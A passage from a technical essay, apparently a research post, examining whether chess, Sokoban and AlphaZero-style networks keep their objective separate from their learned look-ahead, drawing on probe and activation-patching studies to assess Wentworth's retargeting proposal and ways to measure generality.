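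Training could correct the assumption about draws. If the designers made $d$ an input and varied it in self-play, as KataGo's designers did with komi, the network would learn how players behave when a draw is worthless to one of them. The king-march game would also need a new output and games to train it.

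## When a network looks ahead internally, is its goal stored separately?

In AlphaZero, programmers wrote the search algorithm, and training produced only the network that guides it. Some other networks seem to learn a kind of internal look-ahead. The best evidence comes from a chess network and from networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If such a network stored its objective separately from its planning, Wentworth's retargeting proposal could work on it.

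Most of the evidence comes from two methods. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact, such as where a piece will go later, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Activation patching* tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

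### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy output of Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off. The policy output learns to match the search's choices, and looking ahead is a good way to predict them, so it is useful for the network to look ahead even though the program around it already does.

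The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and looked for ones that rules of thumb wouldn't solve. They dropped a puzzle if a tiny network (390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million) gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They also dropped it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, or if the opponent's reply was hard to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

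Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. For each puzzle, they altered the position by adding or removing a pawn or by moving a piece. They chose a change that made Leela stop favoring the puzzle's correct move but hardly affected the tiny network's output. Then they ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activity on one square in one of the 15 layers with the activity from the altered position.

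The third move, counting both players' moves, is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching that move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares without an obvious role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

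A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy from the network's activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the answer itself.

The researchers also looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the input to another, here from square to square. One head, L12H12, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible connections between squares, and it often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

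Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the movements of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The heads seem to help work out what the piece would do next.

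These results don't locate an objective in the network. Every puzzle had one winning line, so the future move the probe decoded was always the one ordinary chess favours. The network might represent several lines and then score them, in which case a researcher could look for the score. Or it might represent only lines that resemble wins, because the old objective already determines which lines appear. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and Jenner and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the network compares lines.

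*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines of play and positions with two good lines. Probes could still recover some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy, and L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some kinds of puzzle. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect when those squares differed from the squares of the player's moves, although probes could recover the replies too.

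To study alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's *third* move often raised the odds of the other line's *first* move. So the later part of each line affects the choice between them, as we would expect if the network compared them. But both lines were good by ordinary chess standards, and Cruz didn't find where the comparison happens. Cruz also grants that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results.

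Head L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while head L12H17 is more active in longer puzzles that don't. If parts of the look-ahead have specialised in mating attacks, replacing the objective would leave a planner that is still best at finding mates. This is only a hint, because mating lines differ from other lines in many ways, such as how few replies they allow. Cruz suggests studying look-ahead in chess with slightly different rules, which would be a better test.

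### A preference that researchers could turn down

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* comes closer to editing what a chess network prefers. The study applied Leela's policy output to the activity after each layer to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 68.3% of cases, the final layers replaced the right move, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet one.

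The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. For a feature such as the opponent's threats, they measured

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability of move $m$, $s_m$ is the position after it, and $c$ is a hand-written score for the feature from an old version of Stockfish. A higher $\Delta c$ means that the network's likely moves do more to improve that feature. Using positions from ordinary play, they calculated which change to the activity in layer 13 would raise $\Delta c$, and then pushed the activity the opposite way. With less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and lost 129 that it had solved before.

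So researchers can adjust at least one preference in this network without rebuilding its look-ahead. But safe play and bold play are both ways to win at chess. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on these puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training objective would have favoured that move too. The edit corrected a tendency that was poorly suited to the objective in unusual positions, without changing the objective itself.

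Someone could try the same method on the king-march game by letting $c$ count the rows the king has advanced. If moves that advance the king by a row have a combined probability of 2% and no move takes it back, $\Delta c$ is 0.02, and changing the activity to raise $\Delta c$ would probably make such moves more common. But the formula covers only one move, so a network could pass this test just by stepping forward more often. A harder test would be a position where the king has to step sideways first to get around a blocked square. Choosing the sidestep would suggest that the network had begun to use its look-ahead for the new goal.

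### Plans on a Sokoban board

The Sokoban work goes back to *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), in which Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network by trial and error. The network feeds its internal activity back in as input, and it has no separate model of the game and no search program. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each step. Its internal activity is laid out as a grid that matches the board.

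The network solved 99% of new levels at the easiest of three difficulties. On harder levels, it did about 5% better when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, and concluded that such networks learn an approximate planning method "tailored to the domain".

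Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. For every square, one set of probes predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent, which pushes the boxes, would arrive. Each of the simplest probes received 32 numbers from one square in one layer, yet did far better than probes that received the board itself.

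The predictions, drawn as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and become more accurate if the network gets extra computing steps. They also adapt when walls appear or disappear during a level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements in a similar network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*).

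Four of the same researchers later found that they could read the plan directly from individual *channels*, without probes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). Each channel holds one number for every square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

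The weights show how the network builds a route.

1. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and start short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Others extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend routes also carry these numbers back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
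4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Multiplying the weights in the second step by 1.4 helped the network keep longer routes intact, and it solved a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 levels.

### Changing the route without changing the aim

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether they control behaviour. A probe scores each possible direction $k$ on a square as $w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the activity there and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The researchers replaced $g$ with $g + w_k$, which raises the score for direction $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$.

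The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. In each level, they marked the squares of the short route as ones the agent or box would never use, and added a direction of travel at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits, and after edits of similar size in random directions.

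| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan clearly affects what the agent does, but the edits changed its route without changing its goal. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still finished the level, with the boxes on targets as before. The researchers also chose the new route for each level themselves.

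Experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 suggest that the old goal still operates during such edits. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's actions to match in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success that didn't get a box stuck in an obvious way. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. They point out a less interesting explanation, that they edited only one square and the activity elsewhere still represented the old plan.

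They also trained a probe to predict the next target. A stored "next target" would be a goal in the narrow sense, and changing it might redirect the whole plan. Edits based on this probe changed the agent's actions as intended in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the more lenient count. But the probe predicted the next target poorly, scoring 54.3 out of 100 compared with 86.4 for box directions, so the network could represent the next target better in a way the probe missed.

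### Moving the targets

An easier way to give these networks a new goal is to change the picture they receive. The picture includes the target squares, which differ from level to level, so someone who wants the boxes in another part of the warehouse can draw the targets there. The network then plans new routes with the same parameters.

The picture of the level doesn't specify the aim of putting boxes on targets. No arrangement of targets can specify a different aim, such as keeping every box off them, putting one particular box on one particular target, or using as few pushes as possible however far the agent walks. In Guez and colleagues' training, the reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.01 for every step. These amounts were the same in every level and the network didn't receive them as inputs, so training never required it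 to plan for any others. The network can handle new target positions because it had to handle many of them in training, just as DeepCubeAg did with patterns of stickers.

### Where does a plan get its score?

A researcher trying to retarget the planning itself would want to find the step that judges plans. Bush and colleagues include such a step in their definition of planning, but their evidence for it is a set of examples. In one, the arrows first trace an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, and a longer route then replaces it. The network must respond to the blockage somehow, but we can't tell from the example what the network measures when it judges a plan.

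In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues searched the network for a stored value for each plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't produce several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

The competition between directions in the 2025 study is the nearest thing to an evaluation step in any of the studies covered here. In a level with two equally good routes, one going down first and the other right, the researchers removed the weights through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. But this competition only keeps the larger of two numbers. The signals that spread from targets, boxes and walls determine how large each number is. Reversing the comparison would make the network favour weaker routes, including ones that lead nowhere, and wouldn't give it a new goal.

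Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the route channels resemble a learned value function, since good and bad news spreads along a route and the higher number usually wins. They therefore claim to have found a mesa-optimizer. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes a separate objective less likely. A mesa-optimizer has to represent its objective explicitly, but a value function can guide an agent without doing so, as the list of values for the five rooms did.

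The treatment of path length is a good example. In this network's training, each step cost 0.1, yet the numbers in the route channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The network prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress their rivals. If the owner decided that long routes were better, there would be no stored step cost to change. The preference comes from how fast routes grow. (The researchers did use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.)

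The aim of reaching targets is also spread across different weights. Some start routes at targets, and others stop routes from running past them. Both would need to change if boxes had to stay away from targets. Making targets send out negative numbers, as walls do, might be enough to reverse part of the aim, and that would be a fairly small edit. None of the studies covered here tried this or any other replacement of the criterion.

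### How to test for a separate objective

A Sokoban network could provide a direct test. Suppose the new objective is for the agent itself to stand on a target, in levels where boxes block the way. The board and the legal moves stay the same, but the agent has to clear a path instead of delivering the boxes. If the unedited network pushes a box onto the only target within reach, that move serves the old objective but works against the new one.

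The researcher would edit the network once and then test it, without further changes, on hundreds of new levels. Marking a route in each level wouldn't count, because the researcher would be doing the planning. The edited network should reach the new goal far more often than the original or than copies with random edits of the same size. It should also do better when given extra computation steps, and its route channels should show paths for the agent that end at targets. These results would be strong evidence that the network was using its old planning machinery for a new objective.

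A failure would be harder to interpret, since the researcher might have edited the wrong place. To narrow the search, the researcher could train a copy of the network on the new objective, then transfer the changed weights into the original a few at a time to find the smallest group that switches its objective. If a small group also worked on levels that weren't used to choose it, the objective would be fairly easy to replace. If the switch took most of the weights, the network probably has no compact objective to replace, although further training can also change weights unrelated to the objective.

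Mini Pac-Man, a simplified version of the arcade game, may suit this experiment even better. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network that plays it, and Guez and colleagues mention a public version with five different reward structures. A researcher could train two networks from the same starting parameters, each on a different reward structure, and test whether transferring a small group of weights makes one network pursue the other's reward in mazes it has not seen.

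## Does look-ahead with a built-in evaluation count as general search?

A programmer can rewrite AlphaZero's rule for scoring finished games in a few lines, and the search will apply the new rule wherever it reaches the end of a game, but everywhere else it will evaluate positions with a network trained on the old rule. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a good plan for it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a program like AlphaZero qualifies. Some think it does, because the search optimizes for the true result and the network only speeds it up. Others doubt that a trained system's skill can be separated from its objective, and still others treat generality as a matter of degree.

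### The network as a cache

The best argument that AlphaZero counts as general search comes from the discussion under Turner's (2024) post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Turner argues that rewards in modern reinforcement learning are tools for adjusting a network's parameters and don't generally produce a system that seeks reward. One commenter replied that AlphaZero does seek reward.

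The commenter starts from the fact that Monte Carlo tree search finds the best move in the limit. As the tree grows, more of its branches end in finished games with true results, until every branch does and errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. On this view the network is a *cache*, a store of earlier results that the program reuses to run faster, without changing what it computes. AlphaZero will give up a piece, however highly the network values it, once the search finds that doing so wins.

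As evidence, the commenter noted that tree-search programs for Go and chess give up territory or pieces to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. Such programs clearly maximise the chance of winning rather than the margin. But AlphaZero's value output also estimates the result rather than the margin, so its network would have the same preference without any search.

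The argument fits older Monte Carlo programs better. These had no trained evaluation, so from each new position they played random moves to the end of the game and applied the terminal scoring. Such a program can take a new objective immediately. Suppose Black completes a chain in 60% of random games from some Hex position. In misère Hex, where completing a chain loses, Black would win the other 40%. Subtracting from 100% is exact here, unlike with a trained value output, because random players move the same way under either rule. The estimate measures the new objective, though it is a poor guide to skilled play.

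AlphaZero uses its network's value output instead of these random games. If that output is a cache, then after the objective changes it still holds answers for the old one. A programmer who changes what a cached function computes has to empty the cache, so that the program recomputes each answer. AlphaZero's network can't be emptied, because it returns a number for every position and nothing marks the number as out of date. If the cache argument is right, anyone who changes the terminal scoring should also retrain or discard the network.

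### How long the errors take to wash out

The commenter was defending a claim about the reward AlphaZero trained on. The claim extends to a new objective only if somebody changes the terminal scoring and the search tree reaches finished games. Without the new scoring, more search only brings the program closer to perfect play for the old objective.

With 30 legal moves per position, there are 729 million possible lines of six half-moves. At AlphaZero's 80,000 positions a second, examining them all would take two and a half hours per move. In the king-march game, a full search to the shortest win, 13 half-moves away, would take about six million years.

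General methods help a great deal. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in chess programs, skips lines that can't affect the choice of move, whatever the objective. At best it reduces the 13 half-moves to about 23 billion positions, which would take a little over three days to search. But it comes close to that only if the program examines the best move first in each position, and the old network can't reliably identify that move in the new game. Other wins are much farther away. According to *Truth From Zero?*, some positions in chess endgame tables take more than 500 moves to win, and programs without the tables would miss many of those moves.

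"AlphaZero can take a new objective" could therefore mean two things:

- For every objective, there is some amount of search with which it plays well.
- There is one affordable amount of search with which it plays well for every objective in a broad range.

The weaker claim is true of any search that would eventually complete the tree, even one with no network, so it doesn't depend on anything AlphaZero has learned. Wentworth's retargeting proposal needs something close to the stronger claim, because a retargeted system is useful only if it can pursue its new goal in a practical amount of time.

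Results about tree search also give little reason to expect fast convergence. Researchers have proved that UCT, the most popular form of Monte Carlo tree search, finds the best move in the limit, but that in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) proves that more search can even make UCT's decisions worse. The proof uses an invented family of games in which every position is a win for one side or the other, and the result holds even if the program evaluates every leaf perfectly.

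Suppose every player in a winning position has two moves, one that keeps the win and one that gives it up. A program in such a position compares its two moves by averaging evenly over all positions a fixed number of half-moves ahead.

| Half-moves ahead | Positions still won after the right move | Positions won after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
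| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

As the program searches deeper, its averages reflect more of the later blunders by both sides, and the two moves become harder to tell apart.

UCT normally avoids this by giving most of its visits to moves that score well. The proof applies only if UCT's exploration constant is at least about 6,200 for a search of 800 positions. AlphaZero uses a different formula, with a constant of about 1.25, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Nguyen and Ramanujan also report harmful effects in experiments on a range of their games, but they cite earlier work on another kind of search that found the problem uncommon in real games.

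Haque (2021), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, also provides some evidence from chess. It checked a network-guided search against endgame tables for three and four pieces, using several search budgets. In some positions, the policy output alone was correct but the search was wrong at every budget tested. The objective was ordinary chess throughout, so a moderate amount of extra search can fail to correct an error, or introduce one, even when the goal has not changed.

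### Does the search or the network do most of the work?

Turner replied that he would call a planner "reward-driven" if it was effective and most of its optimization came from direct search. He thought AlphaZero failed this test because it was still extremely good without the tree search.

Search can add well over a thousand Elo points to a chess network, but we can't tell from this gain whether search supplies most of the playing strength, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. The answer also changes with the search budget.

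The two sides also disagree about how much of AlphaZero's skill to credit to search. Its network learned from millions of searches, so the commenter can count the network's skill as stored search. Turner counts only what search contributes when the program chooses a move. For retargeting, Turner's approach is the right one, because the stored searches all served the old objective.

### Does a trained system come in two clean parts?

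Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that many arguments about dangerous AI depend on the assumption that an intelligence can take in any objective and optimize it, so that giving it the wrong one leads to catastrophe. He doubted that current systems work that way. In his view, training gives a policy heuristics that tend to go with high reward, and the policy simply carries them out.

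Shah thought that if AGI came within a decade or two, it would probably contain an internal optimizer. But he expected it to be a mishmash of heuristics that nobody could decompose into "here are the objectives, and here is the intelligence", just as nobody can do this very well for a person. When the interviewer asked why that would be safer, Shah said he didn't know that it would be, only that it made him less confident in the original arguments.

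If he is right, a researcher trying to retarget such a system might find no single objective to replace. The system might not even pursue one objective consistently in unfamiliar situations. A person, for example, may plan to raise a family and later decide to devote their life to public service. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* likewise argues that optimization inside current networks probably won't form a module clearly distinct from the rest of the network.

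Shah was talking about policies that training produces, but AlphaZero also has parts that people wrote. Its rules, move generator and search procedure contain nothing about winning and would work unchanged in the king-march game. Its terminal scoring contains only the objective. Together, these parts make a complete but weak program that can take a new goal. Only the network's trained estimates would be wrong for that goal, but the network uses the same parameters to represent how the pieces interact and to judge who is winning, so the objection applies to the part that makes AlphaZero strong.

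Soemers and colleagues met the same difficulty when they moved networks between games. They defined a correct transfer by assuming that the old and new games differed only in how the program represents them. Without that assumption, they would have needed detailed knowledge of each game, because the rules, best strategies and value functions might all differ. For misère Hex, a transfer that was correct by this definition preserved values that were wrong for the new game.

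An earlier approach, by Banerjee and Stone (2007), may avoid some of this mixing. It transferred value functions that used features of the game tree's shape, which aren't specific to any one game. One such feature could be the number of moves that win immediately. A program would count these moves using the current rules, so the count would be right under a new win condition, although the weight the program gives it might not be.

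Designers might also be able to train systems to keep the objective separate, and use interpretability tools to check the result. This would be attractive if it reduced efficiency only a little. One participant in an online discussion of the idea suspected that a system without a clean separation would be more efficient, mainly because humans and animals don't seem to have two clearly separate parts, but wasn't sure.

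### A scale from heuristics to search

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) argue that a general search must take its target as an input. They count both A* and Monte Carlo tree search as retargetable. In A*, the target is a coordinate that the heuristic uses, and in Monte Carlo tree search it is the evaluation function. AlphaZero can take a new target in this sense, but supplying one is much harder than in A*, because a new evaluation function for chess is a network with millions of parameters that somebody has to train, while a new coordinate is two numbers.

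One commenter suggested a spectrum from pure heuristics to general-purpose search, with "searchy" things in between. As a system moves toward general-purpose search, heuristics become less useful and the system searches in more situations, until perhaps it uses search for everything.

The post also suggests a way to measure how much the search contributes. Picking one option out of $2^N$ takes $N$ bits of optimization, and the measure is how many of those bits come from the search. Choosing one of 30 legal moves takes 4.9 bits. If the policy output narrows the choice to three moves and the search picks one of those, the policy output supplies 3.3 bits and the search supplies 1.6. In Shah's example of a system with $10^{15}$ operations and $10^{100}$ possible plans, picking one plan takes about 332 bits, and comparing plans could supply no more than 50 of them. Whatever generated the plans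 would have to supply the other 282.

Some of those 282 bits may not depend on the goal. NicholasKees and janus point out that almost any long trip requires booking a flight and getting to the airport, so a planner can rule out most plans before it knows the destination. In chess, knowing that a wall of pawns blocks the way is useful both for checkmate and for moving a king across the board. A count of bits measures how much a system relies on search, but the system's ability to take a new goal also depends on how many of the remaining bits are specific to the old goal.

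Another online discussion describes a game at the search end of the scale. Two players start from an empty string and take turns adding an A or a B. After each turn, a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a fixed scrambling of the text that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. The first player wins if, after ten turns, the first bit of the result is 1. A heuristic has no known pattern to use, but a search can easily examine all 1,024 sequences of moves. If the rule changed to the second bit, the same search would play just as well with the same amount of computation.

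The scale is harder to apply when the search happens inside a trained network. A transformer can't run one layer repeatedly in a single pass, so if its search used an evaluation function, it would have to learn a separate copy for every stage. A researcher who replaced the objective in one copy might leave others unchanged.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as search. Critics object that Wentworth's definition would include a lookup table, while its defenders reply that it excludes methods that solve only a few problems. A later post, *Searching for Searching for Search*, concludes that looking for search inside networks raises such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

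### Four systems under a new objective

The following table applies the three views to four systems after somebody changes the objective.

| | A* with a computed heuristic | AlphaZero with new terminal scoring | Network that plays without search | Finished endgame table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody edits | The goal | The function that scores finished games | Only parameters are available to edit | The entries for finished positions |
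| What still works | The map, the search and the rule for computing estimates | The rules, the move generator and the search | Perhaps some internal features | The list of positions |
| What needs recomputing | The estimates, during the search | The value and policy outputs, by training | Much of the network, by training | The other entries, by running the table builder again |
| Does it optimize the true result, with the network as a cache? | Yes, with no trained cache | Yes, but only with enough search | No, there is only the cache | No, it is an exact cache for the old game |
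| Are skill and objective separate? | Yes | In the code, but not in the network | No | No |
| Where is it on the scale? | Near general search | In the middle | Near pure heuristics, unless it searches internally | At the lookup end |

The endgame table plays the old game perfectly but cannot adjust to a new one, so skill at one objective is no evidence of generality. If the program that builds the table counts as part of the system, then the system can adjust, because the program can take a new rule for scoring finished positions and produce another perfect table.

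The same is true of AlphaZero. Its training procedure accepts any win condition a programmer can write, so AlphaZero together with its training is very general, though it needs 44 million games for each new objective. Whether a system can take a new goal therefore depends on what we count as part of the system, and it may be more useful to ask how much work the change requires.

### Measuring generality by its cost

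One could measure generality by the extra search a system needs to do as well on a new objective as on the old one. Let $B$ be the search budget needed to reach a given standard of play:

$$\kappa = \frac{B(\text{old network, new objective})}{B(\text{old network, old objective})}$$

For a route finder that runs A*, $\kappa$ is usually close to 1. In the corridor of eleven cells, an agent in cell 6 with the old value function needed to look one step ahead (3 sequences) to head for the old prize and seven steps ahead (2,187 sequences) to head for the new one, so $\kappa$ is 729. An agent that scored every leaf as zero would need six steps, or 729 sequences. Losing useful guidance therefore multiplies the search by 243, and being misled by the old values multiplies it by only another 3.

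The number of plans a program has to generate can rise very steeply as the new objective gets farther from the old one. Suppose the program generates plans with its old heuristics and scores them correctly by the new objective, and their scores follow a bell curve. The best of 100 plans will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. If an acceptable plan has to be 3 standard deviations above the average, about one plan in 740 will qualify. If it has to be 5 above, only about one in 3.5 million will.

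Retraining takes less computation than extra search if the new game is played enough times. If AlphaZero's training games had 80 positions each, its 44 million games at 800 simulations per move took about 2.8 trillion simulations. Suppose the old network needed 80,000 simulations per move to play a new game as well as a retrained network would with 800. Retraining would then save computation overall after about 36 million moves, or 900,000 games at 40 moves each. For only a few games, it would take less computation to keep the old network and wait longer for each move. The hundredfold increase is only an assumption, and it could be far larger for misère Hex.

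The main problem with $\kappa$ is that some objectives are harder than others. Under Mark Xu's original pawn objective, for example, every game gets the same score, so any program would do perfectly without searching and would look extremely general when measured by $\kappa$. A very difficult objective would make the same program look narrow, even if its network provided good guidance.

Nguyen and Ramanujan's games have a parameter, the *critical rate*, that could help match objectives by difficulty. In a winning position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and the critical rate is the probability that any other move loses it. With 30 moves per position and a critical rate of 0.1, a player who moves at random has a 36% chance of still being in a winning position after ten of their own moves. With a critical rate of 0.95, the chance is about one in 76 billion.

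They also estimated the critical rate in real chess positions, using deep Stockfish searches to decide who was winning. In about 40–50% of the positions, more than nine tenths of the other moves changed the winner. This probably overstates how often a single move changes the result in chess, because they ignored draws and counted any advantage as a win. The critical rate also leaves out how long a game takes to finish, which matters a great deal to a planner that searches to a fixed depth. Measuring the rate for a new objective would require a strong program that already plays the new game.

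A better approach is to compare two networks on the same new objective:

$$\kappa' = \frac{B(\text{old network, new objective})}{B(\text{new network, new objective})}$$

Both budgets are now for the same game and standard of play, so the game's difficulty affects both. In the corridor, $\kappa'$ is also 729, because an agent with correct values for the new prize needs only one step of look-ahead. In larger games, $\kappa'$ depends on how well the new network has been trained. The network trained only on misère Hex, for example, would be a low standard, since the transferred network easily overtook it with further training.

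Small chess endings would avoid that problem. A program could build exact tables for both objectives, for example one that scores stalemate as a draw and one that scores it as a win. A researcher could then raise the search budget of a network trained under the old rule until it chose correct moves as often as a network trained under the new rule. The two budgets would give $\kappa'$ directly, though it would probably be lower than in full chess, where the end of the game is much farther away.
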